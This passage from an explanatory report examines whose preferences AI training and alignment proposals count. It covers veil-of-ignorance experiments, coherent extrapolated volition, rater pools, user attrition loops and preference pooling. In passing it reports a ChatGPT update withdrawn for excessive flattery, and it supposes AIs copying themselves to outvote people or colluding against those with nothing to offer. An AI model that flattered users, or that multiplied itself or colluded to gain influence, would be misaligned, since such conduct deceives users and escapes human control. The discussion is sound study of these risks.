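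Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the idea to AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants, 2,101 of whom passed the comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three were people, but they were bots. The participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help the group. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the densest fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle "prioritarian", but they define it as maximizing the minimum, so this report calls it maximin.

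| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | larger and preregistered | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | real-time game, preregistered | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | principles labelled only "A" and "B" | no significant effect |

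An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of people who choose to help the worst off from, say, 50% to 72%. The two large studies deserve the most trust, and their effects are much smaller than the first study's. In the fifth study, participants still saw bar charts of who would get what, but the description didn't mention disadvantage, and the veil had no clear effect. This suggests that the wording explains part of the effect in the other studies.

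After the harvest, participants learned of a new random position and said which principle they would choose next time. In the second study, some who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. People who had chosen to maximize the harvest were much less likely to keep their choice, and the veil made little difference (29% against 33%).

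Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness drove these choices more than fear of ending up with a bad field. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, and their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison favors fairness, because participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst off will naturally call it fair. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) provides better evidence. It compared people's choices between distributions of wealth with their choices between equivalent gambles for themselves, and found that their social preferences were independent of their attitudes to risk. This is a difficulty for Harsanyi and Buchak, who both derive social preferences from attitudes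 to risk, though they are describing how people ought to reason.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the AI experiments with human participants. All the participants in the first four studies, and probably the fifth, lived in Britain. In *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers told PsyPost that they would like to see the work repeated across regions and cultures. *NormCoRe* reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents' judgments could differ from people's and varied with the underlying model and the language, so the rerun is a poor substitute for a human replication.

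Weidinger and colleagues also suggest that the veil could help people with different politics agree on principles for AI. A laboratory experiment reported in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* gives some reason to doubt this. Asking participants to state their moral views behind a veil made them less selfish, but also made them disagree more about what is fair.

Someone who chose to help the worst off in the harvesting game does not necessarily follow maximin. The game offered only two principles, so a prioritarian with a moderate γ or someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum could have made the same choice. The assistant also only added trees, so nobody had to decide whether it could strip one player's field to give the others a few more. Every player belonged to the group whose harvest the assistant was meant to increase.

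## Whether the people who are counted can stand in for those who are not

People often care about others even when they lose something by it, as some participants in the harvesting experiments did when they kept choosing to help the worst off. If the people an optimizer counts care about those it leaves out, giving the counted people what they want will include looking after the others, so the exclusion may do little harm.

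According to Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell holds that human preferences already include some concern for animals' well-being. He also doubts that people should build a machine that cares about animals directly, because it would then care about them more than people do.

### How far a little concern goes

Suppose the optimizer in the 100-person example maximizes what the 95 want, and they want some well-being for the five as well as for themselves. Let X be the total well-being of the 95, Y the total for the five, and α the weight that the 95 put on the five. If their wishes are logarithmic, the optimizer maximizes

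(1 − α) log X + α log Y, with X + Y = 1,000

One more unit for the five adds α/Y to this sum, and one more unit for the 95 adds (1 − α)/X. These are equal when Y = 1,000α, so the five get a share α of the pool.

With α = 0.01, the five have 10 units between them, or 2 each, which is 20% of their former level but twenty times the floor. The other 95 rise to about 10.4 each. At γ = 2, society's loss is about 14%, compared with 83% when the 95 cared nothing for the five. To keep the five at 10 each, α would have to be 0.05, which is their share of the population.

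The logarithm matters as much as α here. It makes the first few units for someone near zero so valuable that even people who care very little will provide them. If the 95 value every unit equally, the optimizer maximizes (1 − α)X + αY, and moving a unit to the five subtracts 1 − α and adds α. This lowers the total whenever α is below one half, so the five would still be at the floor with α = 0.49. The square root lies between these cases, but with α = 0.01 it would give the five only 0.02 each, which is below the floor, so they would stay at 0.1.

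People also have to act on their concern together. Suppose each of the 95 holds an equal part of the pool and decides alone how much to give, with the same logarithmic wishes and α = 0.01. A gift helps the five no matter who makes it, so everyone leaves most of the giving to everyone else. The gifts then add up to about 0.1 units instead of 10. Unlike private charity, an optimizer that serves all 95 at once avoids this problem.

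A larger pool might also lead people to give a larger share of it to others. Selfish wants tend to be satisfied eventually, while a wish to help others may not be, since there is usually someone else to help. Suppose people's wishes are logarithmic in their own total but linear in the total of those they want to help. With α = 0.01, they keep the first 99 units and give away the rest, which is 1% of a pool of 100 units but more than 99% of a pool of 100,000.

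Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) finds some force in this argument but doesn't rely on it. Some selfish wants are never satisfied. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxies than a rival has. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This share may be low partly because each donor decides alone. But even people who would spend a fortune on a cause may choose one that does nothing for the excluded.

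### Coherent extrapolated volition and whom it counts

One well-known proposal for AI would rely heavily on people's concern for others. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people were better informed, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. In its example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his words without helping him.

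Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would model people's minds, predict what they would want after much more learning and reflection, and act where the predictions agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an AI that stops anyone from turning people into paperclips but doesn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about.

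CEV would count every living human, far more people than today's training data cover. Animals, the dead and people not yet born would matter only as far as living humans, on reflection, wanted them to. The hope is that reflection would raise α, and that a few people who care strongly would be enough to protect them. Arbital argues that hardly anyone in a world with superintelligent AI would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

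Reflection could also go badly for those left out. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful argument that it is wrong to have children. If extrapolated humanity agreed with Benatar, the future people the living were supposed to represent would never exist.

Arbital gives several reasons for counting living humans who have no power, such as young children and uncontacted tribes. Ignoring their wishes would be unkind, they will live in the future the AI shapes, and their relatives might object. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that rival groups could accept without fighting.

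Its case against including animals starts from the possibility that animals matter less than their defenders think. If animals do matter, extrapolated humans will realize it and protect them, whereas designers who include animals from the start may lock in a mistake. It also argues that nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want, and that it might be something horrible. Finally, some people don't care about animals and might think it unfair to settle the question in advance, while those who do care can use part of their influence to protect animals.

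Arbital concedes that the worries about mistakes and strange preferences would equally justify counting only the people who built the AI. It answers that the rest of humanity, unlike animals, could support the project, permit it or turn against it. Dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't do any of these either, but the living can still decide to include them. Arbital says much the same about intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, whose wishes might also be very alien.

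But an infant can't turn against the project any more than a chimpanzee can. Her relatives might, but so might people who care about chimpanzees. The case for treating them differently therefore depends on the claim that ignoring powerless humans is worse than ignoring powerless animals, which many defenders of animals would dispute.

Yudkowsky worried about what CEV would do if only 20% of people turned out to be nice. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since none of the voters would be among the victims. He refused to rule this out with a built-in bill of rights, because he thought programmers who fix the outcome in advance are taking over the world. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who looks at the result and either approves it or stops the AI.

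Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem and describes a longer procedure to deal with it. The AI works out what everyone would want, then checks the result against the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the contributors would reject it, the AI recalculates, leaving out any part of a person's will that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they would reject the new result too, the AI shuts down.

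This may well help, but the contributors also stand in for the victims. Their veto protects the tortured beings only if the contributors care about them, and the contributors are a much smaller and less representative group than humanity.

### Counting every sentient being

Moret compares CEV with two imaginary versions of it, one that counts only men and one that counts only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. We would reject the men-only version even though men might, on reflection, care about women as much as about themselves, because the risk that they wouldn't is too great. Moret thinks we should reject a humans-only version for the same reason.

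The risk may be greater for animals and for digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. People tend to care less about those who are unlike them, and Moret points to factory farming, where animals suffer enormously so that people can enjoy a slightly better meal. An advanced civilization might also spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds, which would be easy to copy. Keeping a human population in misery takes constant effort, because people resist or stop having children, but many animals and digital minds would go on suffering without any such effort.

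Moret's alternative, Sentientist CEV, extrapolates the wishes of every sentient being and adds new beings as they come into existence. The AI does not count beings who might exist later, because if it did, it could create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and serve them at everyone else's expense. Moret answers the worry about strange preferences by pointing out that the AI would count prey as well as predators, and that few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape extreme suffering. Moret responds to doubts about which beings matter by arguing that a non-negligible chance of sentience is enough reason to include a being.

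Baum's example of robots that manage livestock shows how giving animals standing could change the outcome. Robots that learned their values only from humans might continue the abuse of farm animals, or make it worse if they replaced sympathetic farmhands and adopted a callous manager's values. If the robots also learned from the animals, they might find ways to treat them better without producing less food. They might also set the animals free.

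Including animals requires some way to find out what they want. Animals can't answer questionnaires, and we can't even observe people who don't exist yet, so Baum suggests that someone might have to speak for them. A cow's representative tries to report the cow's interests, which then count in full, whereas a shopper who feels a little sorry for cows gives their interests only a little weight.

The number of beings counted is harder to deal with. Baum points out that AIs with standing could copy themselves until they outvoted everyone else. Refusing them a vote for that reason would resemble apartheid, in which a white minority disenfranchised a black majority. Moret's rule lets existing beings decide which new ones to create, but a majority could still use that power to create minds that agree with the majority. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social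 Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could try to bias an AI by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build Sentientist CEV. An AI designed to value digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. An error that reversed the AI's goal would be worse, and pushing for the proposal could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. These risks are strong reasons for caution about the attempt, but they don't bear on whether animals deserve to count.

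Both proposals illustrate Baum's argument that designers must decide who has standing before they can aggregate anything. Yudkowsky would let extrapolated humanity decide whether to admit chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees would have no say in that decision.

### Whether people are safe for one another

So far, the main danger has been exclusion, and the main remedy has been to include more beings. In an essay on trust and AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether humans could trust one another with the power that CEV would give an AI. AI safety researchers often argue that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing of worth in the future. Their standard example is an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ slightly from one another. If small differences are enough for disaster, most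 humans may be "paperclippers" relative to one another.

The worry can be illustrated with classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Today they agree about a great deal, including the value of curing painful diseases. But given unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would remove everything that could suffer. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experience is best, and each might find the other's universe nearly worthless. Similarly, in the earlier example of two people sharing 20 units, a 1% difference in weights left one of them at the floor.

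The people who are counted could stand in for the rest if everyone would come to agree after enough thought, but Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in different directions. They are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal, and it may end once everyone has plenty of both. Some of it comes from pressure to conform, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy after heavy pressure from the US government. Even if everyone would reach the same view on reflection, many people might decline to follow it.

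People don't need to agree if they can satisfy their wants with few resources. Forethought imagines giving the Milky Way to people with ordinary tastes and the other reachable galaxies to utilitarians, so that both groups get almost everything they want. A tiny amount of concern for the people left out could have a similar effect. In the 100-person example, if the pool were a million times larger and the 95 had logarithmic wishes with an α of one in a million, each of the five would end up with 200 units. If the 95 instead valued every further unit equally, the five would still get only the floor.

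In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes a peaceful sect of humans who like spending their money on paperclips. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip-making AI.) They grow rich honestly and eventually control most of the universe's resources, but they respect everyone else's rights and leave them "backyards" that are huge by today's standards. Carlsmith thinks this would waste an enormous amount of potential, but it would still be very different from a future in which the sect killed everyone else and took their property.

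The sect's neighbours are safe because its members respect boundaries and give other people's preferences some weight in their own right. That protects people who have a recognized space of their own, but not someone trapped in another person's backyard. Carlsmith adds that owning a backyard doesn't entitle anyone to abuse children or digital minds in it. He also argues that the reasons for including all humans in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) apply to some AIs, if they have moral status and already share the world with us. If having different values from ours were enough reason to leave them out, many humans could be left out too.

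Carlsmith's other main reply is that people have never depended on having identical values. They live together partly because nobody has enough power to impose their own values on everyone else. On this view, the danger is giving any agent, human or AI, unchecked control. But dividing power among several AIs might not help humans much, because the AIs could make deals with one another and ignore people who had nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves.

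A commenter on the essay objects that powerful newcomers with different values don't always make things worse. Most of us are probably better off in a world of 8 billion people than we would be in one of 800 million, although each of us has a smaller share of the power. The comparison is reassuring only if the newcomers trade with us and don't unite against us, as the commenter accepts.

### Bargaining and resistance

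Unlike an omitted attribute such as clean air, people left out of an objective can respond by complaining, going to court, striking or voting. The residents of Leonia responded by closing their streets. Shared interests protect excluded people only by accident, but excluded people can also choose to withhold something that others need.

Suppose the five in the 100-person example can stage a strike that would reduce the other 95's total by 20 units. If the optimizer leaves the five at the floor of 0.1 units each, the 95 get 999.5 units and lose 20 of them to the strike. The optimizer would therefore rather give the five any total up to 20.5 units, or 4.1 each, if that prevents the strike. What they actually get, between 0.1 and 4.1 each, depends on how well they bargain, whether the optimizer can foresee the strike, and whether it can prevent one using fewer units. If it could suppress the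 strike for 3 units, it would concede at most 0.7 each.

Bargaining protects people according to their power rather than their need. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that if CEV aims to avoid conflict, its designers should give each person enough influence to have no reason to fight the project. Equal weights would take a great deal of influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who could cause the most trouble. Weights that satisfied them would leave less influence for everyone else.

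According to Forethought, much of the past progress against discrimination and cruelty came from groups who spoke up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. Other groups depend on someone else's concern. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organize. Designers could make digital minds that never complain about serving people, and future people can't object to anything yet.

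Bargaining can also reward people for being willing to do harm. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding this problem in a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates for different views negotiate and a randomly chosen one becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, failing to agree is then worth at most

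0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

That is worse than a future with nothing in it, so the 99% would hand over all the resources to be left alone. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point. It also shows that the argument for letting counted people stand in for the rest assumes α is never negative. Someone who wants others to suffer has a negative α, and an optimizer that served her faithfully would harm the people it excluded even when this freed no resources for anyone else.

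## Who supplies the preferences that AI training uses, and how people drop out

People's preferences, including their kind or cruel wishes for one another, can influence the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT through four main channels: raters paid by developers, feedback from users, AI models that act as raters, and written principles.

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter pressing a tenant to move out. The letter affects the tenant at least as much as the landlord, but she takes no part in the conversation. Whether the model's training protects her depends on where the preferences used in that training come from.

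### Raters, users and written rules

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to a request, paid raters choose the ones they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the first model's answers during further training, and the first model's objective is to raise that score.

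The pool of raters can be small. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons from about 40 contractors. It asked them to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that the training reduced their judgments to a single score. They add that developers have often relied on crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. A rater who compares two drafts of the landlord's letter may mark down the crueller one, particularly if she rents her own home, but the tenant then depends on the sympathy of a rater who is a stranger.

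Users can also rate answers, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an extra training signal for an update to ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering, and it thought the ratings had contributed to the problem. Ratings also leave people out. A landlord can reward the chatbot for a letter that frightens a tenant, but the tenant can't rate the letter. People who have never used the chatbot or have given up on it don't rate its answers either.

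AI raters do some of this work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its choices replace those of human raters. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the list draws on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and on the work of AI labs. Under one principle, the model picks the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to "a non-western audience". Nobody from that audience takes part, although it includes most of humanity. One advantage for the tenant is that a principle about third parties would apply to every letter, whoever asked for it.

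Developers also write longer rulebooks, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one input among several.

One of the Spec's goals is to prevent serious harm to users "or others", so the tenant has some protection. But OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, with OpenAI's firmest rules overriding the rest, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own. The tenant can't give instructions, and her interests only limit what the model may do for the landlord, much as in the earlier remedy that forbids an optimizer from making excluded people worse off.

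In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This seems to help the tenant, though OpenAI's staff still decide what care means for her. The Spec is also partly a target, and OpenAI acknowledged in March that its models did not yet fully match it.

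In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that the people with a stake in an AI system typically don't label its data. They want everyone affected to have a say at each stage of development, starting with whether to build the system. Advocacy groups or regulators could speak for people who lack the technical knowledge. A tenants' union, for example, could comment on how chatbots should write housing letters.

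### Who takes part in the datasets

Researchers have since collected preferences from more varied groups than the early rater pools. One of these collections, PRISM, covers 1,500 people across 75 countries, all of whom speak English and do paid tasks online. The average is 20 people per country, and only the British and American samples are representative of their national census. Most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America probably contribute a handful of people at most.

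Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what these people wrote when the survey asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, but most other values came up in fewer than a quarter. The people who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to share unpopular views. Some people wanted guardrails on what the AI would say, while others objected to them.

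The exact percentages are uncertain because the answers averaged only 40 words, and two researchers who independently sorted a sample of them agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the answers vary enough to suggest that a few dozen contractors will miss a great deal.

A larger pool of raters doesn't help if they never see an answer they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a rater who wants a religious one can only choose among those four, and her choice doesn't show that she wanted something else.

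To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each, in a local language. For most requests, the researchers had hand-picked three of the replies from model-generated text to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on self-expression.

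People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly every model's average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 15% of the sets of four replies that a model wrote in the usual way included a traditional reply, and 30% included one that emphasized security. Asking one model for four replies with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

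The researchers used this method to build a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. They balanced each country's sample by age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset fixes much of the problem with the choice of replies, but it still includes no one from the other 190 or so countries.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English replies match the preference scores of only 41% of people. They counted people as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. Someone just below either cutoff counts as unmatched, while someone far above every model counts as matched. The figure shows that the models lean one way, but it doesn't measure how badly they serve the other 59%.

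### Whose opinions models match

An older way to find out whom a model represents is to give it an opinion poll. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to Pew Research Center surveys with those of Americans, and found that the models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people. Durmus and colleagues ran a similar comparison across countries that year, and found that the models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

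Newer work looks at reward models, which shape what a language model learns to say. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models from 2023 on survey questions. A reward model gives each possible answer a score, and Elle converted the scores into percentages that could be compared with the percentages of people who chose each answer. For each question,

match = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages) / (largest possible distance)

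The average over all questions runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. On PRISM, the reward models' match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

The seven models were more consistent in which groups they favoured, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the American survey questions (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.91 for rankings of income groups but only 0.05 for rankings of citizens and non-citizens. The models best matched the views of Southerners with less formal education, and also matched people with incomes under $30,000 well. They were a worse match for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Telling the reward models to favour a particular group's views didn't overcome the bias.

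This is hard to reconcile with the common view that chatbots share the opinions of educated liberals. One reason may be that reward models differ from finished chatbots. Another may be that the groups a language model favours change arbitrarily with the model and the topic, as Boelaert and colleagues found in a study cited by *Population Fidelity* (2026). A group that one model represents badly may do better under another, so no single ranking shows whom AI in general leaves out.

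The match score can also rank a reward model with no preference above one that favours the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose B. A reward model that gives both answers the same score implies a 50–50 split, for a match of 0.90. One that scores A three points higher implies about 95–5, for a match of 0.65. The first model gets the higher match because it favours neither answer, so training with it would not push a chatbot towards either. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns more generally against mistaking high scores on measures like this for genuine alignment.

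How closely a model's opinions match a person's doesn't by itself show whether the model makes that person better or worse off. A devout farmer may disagree with a chatbot about religion and still get good advice from it about his crops, while a tenant may share all the chatbot's political opinions and lose her home because of a letter it wrote. When people disagree with a model about a medical fact, changing the model to match their opinion could harm them.

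Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that even direct comparisons of answers don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer, or whether she chose it for herself or for the public good. To work out society's loss under any of the three welfare rules, we would need to know how much worse the model makes people's lives, which none of these studies measured.

### Asking the public

Developers have also asked members of the public what rules a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a way to train a model on principles from the public. The developer chooses a target population, collects principles from it, then trains a model on them and tests it. The choice of population comes first, as Baum argued it must, so the developer decides who has standing before anyone outside the company has a say. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found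 only one exercise of this kind, which was limited to US citizens.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

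The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The Spec could still serve a small group badly. If 95 people in 100 agreed with it 84% of the time and the other five agreed only 4% of the time, the average would be 80%.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to pass. In one conversation, a researcher who read the participants' explanations inferred that they would want the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals were what they meant.

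Participants said which answers they preferred, without having to consider what would happen if the model gave such answers to everyone. OpenAI's staff raised some of those wider risks, such as someone using looser rules to manipulate people on a large scale. In those cases, the staff spoke for third parties, sometimes against what participants wanted. Asking more people what they would like as users may therefore do little for the tenant, even if many of those people are tenants.

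### How a score rises when people disappear

Developers usually learn how well a product is doing from the people who still use it. If the unhappiest users leave, average satisfaction goes up even though nobody is happier. The lowest score goes up too, so maximin does not prevent this mistake.

In the 100-person example, suppose the five excluded people fall to 0.1 and then drop out of the data, while the other 95 stay at 10.

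| Measure | Everyone at 10 | Five fall to 0.1 | The five vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Minimum | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Equivalent at γ = 2 | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Plain total | 1,000 | 950.5 | 950 |
| Prioritarian total at γ = 2 | −10 | −59.5 | −9.5 |

By the first three measures, society has fully recovered. The plain total does a little better because it stays low, but it falls by only 0.5 when the five vanish, since their welfare was already so low. The prioritarian total ends up higher than it was before anyone was harmed. With γ above 1, the formula gives everyone a negative number, even people who are doing well, so removing anyone raises the total. An optimizer given this total as its objective would therefore be rewarded for removing the worst off, the people the rule is meant to favour.

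Economists met the same problem in measuring poverty. If four people in ten are poor and one of them dies, the poverty rate falls from 40% to 33%. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, show that more refined measures, which account for how far people are below the poverty line, have the same flaw. Poor people tend to die younger than rich people, so the error is systematic. Kanbur and Mukherjee compare it to a well-known objection to average utilitarianism, that it would favour the death of everyone whose well-being is below average.

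Their remedy is to choose a normal lifespan, say 80 years, and count everyone who would be alive today if they had lived that long, including those who have died. Suppose a village always has one poor resident and one rich one, and a newborn with the same income replaces each when they die. If the poor live 40 years and the rich live 80, two poor people and one rich person were born there in the past 80 years. Counting all three raises the poverty rate from one in two to two in three.

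Baland and Decerf estimate that leaving out early deaths understated total deprivation worldwide in 2014 by at least 30%. Correcting for this requires choices that can't be made from the data alone. Kanbur and Mukherjee note that changing the normal lifespan from 80 years to 70 could alter which groups rank as poorest. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) tested a version of the correction on old-age poverty in 11 European countries and found that its size depended on the income they assigned to the dead.

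A developer could similarly keep former users in its measure of satisfaction, but it would have to decide what score to give them. Someone who switched to a better chatbot has lost almost nothing, while someone who gave up because no chatbot understands her language may have lost a great deal. Even a complete list of former users would leave out the tenant, because she was never a user.

### When poor service drives people away

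Missing people distort a measurement in Kanbur and Mukherjee's example, but in AI training their absence can also change what the next model learns. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied a developer that keeps retraining a model on data from its current users in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. People whom the model serves badly are more likely to leave. The next version then has less data from people like them, so it may serve them even worse, causing more of them to leave.

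In their model, a group with λ users in one round has, on average,

λν(R) + b

users in the next. R is the group's average loss, meaning how badly the model serves its members. The retention function ν gives the fraction who stay, which falls as R rises, and b is the number of newcomers. If retention stays constant, the group settles at b/(1 − ν) users. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with 90% retention settles at 10,000 users and one with 50% retention settles at 2,000. Equal numbers of people from both groups try the product, but the second group supplies only a sixth of the data.

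Even a model that starts out fair can end up this way. In one example, half the users want the answer −1 and half want 1. The developer picks the average answer, and each person's loss is the square of her distance from it. With equal groups, the answer is 0 and everyone has the same loss. Suppose the first group happens to grow to 55% of users. The answer moves to −0.1, so the loss is 0.81 for the larger group and 1.21 for the smaller one. If the fraction who stay is e^(−loss), 44% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one stay. The larger group's share grows again, and the answer keeps moving towards −1.

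Whether the balance between the groups is stable depends on how readily people leave. It can be stable if people put up with bad answers because they have nowhere else to go, but they may still be worse off than people who can switch.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a program that sorts data points into two categories. Two groups of users each started with 1,000 members and gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and the program was similarly accurate for both at first. Small random differences then put one group at a disadvantage, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from that group. Its newcomers kept arriving, but the program was so inaccurate for them that many soon left, while the other group kept growing.

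They then tested part of the process on people, using a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. The share of African-American English ranged from 10% to 90% across versions. Each crowdworker used one version to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The study collected 1,000 responses.

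The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds. They compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, with a method that gives more weight to the worst-served cases. For the African-American English tweets, the second method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other dialect. By the formula above, that rise in retention would double the group's eventual size.

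The experiment doesn't show that real communities drop out in this way. The researchers assigned crowdworkers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it, and nobody had to decide whether to leave a product they relied on. The program predicted each word only from the one before it, which made it far simpler than a modern language model. The study mainly shows how easily the cycle can start when a developer retrains on data from the users who remain.

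*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that some attempts at fairness can make the cycle worse. A fairness rule can keep both groups represented if it equalizes whatever makes people leave, but may fail if it equalizes something else. Suppose a lender makes mistakes at the same rate for two groups, but wrongly refuses loans to one and wrongly grants them to the other. If wrongful refusals make people leave, the first group will shrink.

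Developers can weaken the cycle by recruiting raters from the whole population, including people who have stopped using the product or never started. YouGov did this in five countries when it recruited national samples for Zhang and colleagues. This approach gets former users and non-users into the data, but a minority may still have little influence once the developer pools everyone's answers.

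## What pooling does to minority preferences

A representative sample of raters includes minorities in the right proportions, but the developer still has to combine everyone's choices into one reward model. The usual method is pooling, which fits the model to all the comparisons without recording who made them. Comparisons don't directly record how strongly anyone feels, so pooling can overlook a minority with a great deal at stake.

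### How choices reveal strength of preference

Some information about strength survives because people are inconsistent. Someone who slightly prefers one answer will often pick the other, whereas someone with a strong preference rarely will. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this into a formula. Let u(A) be a person's utility from answer A, meaning how good the answer is for her on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that she picks A over B is

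1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The number β sets how closely her choices follow her utilities.

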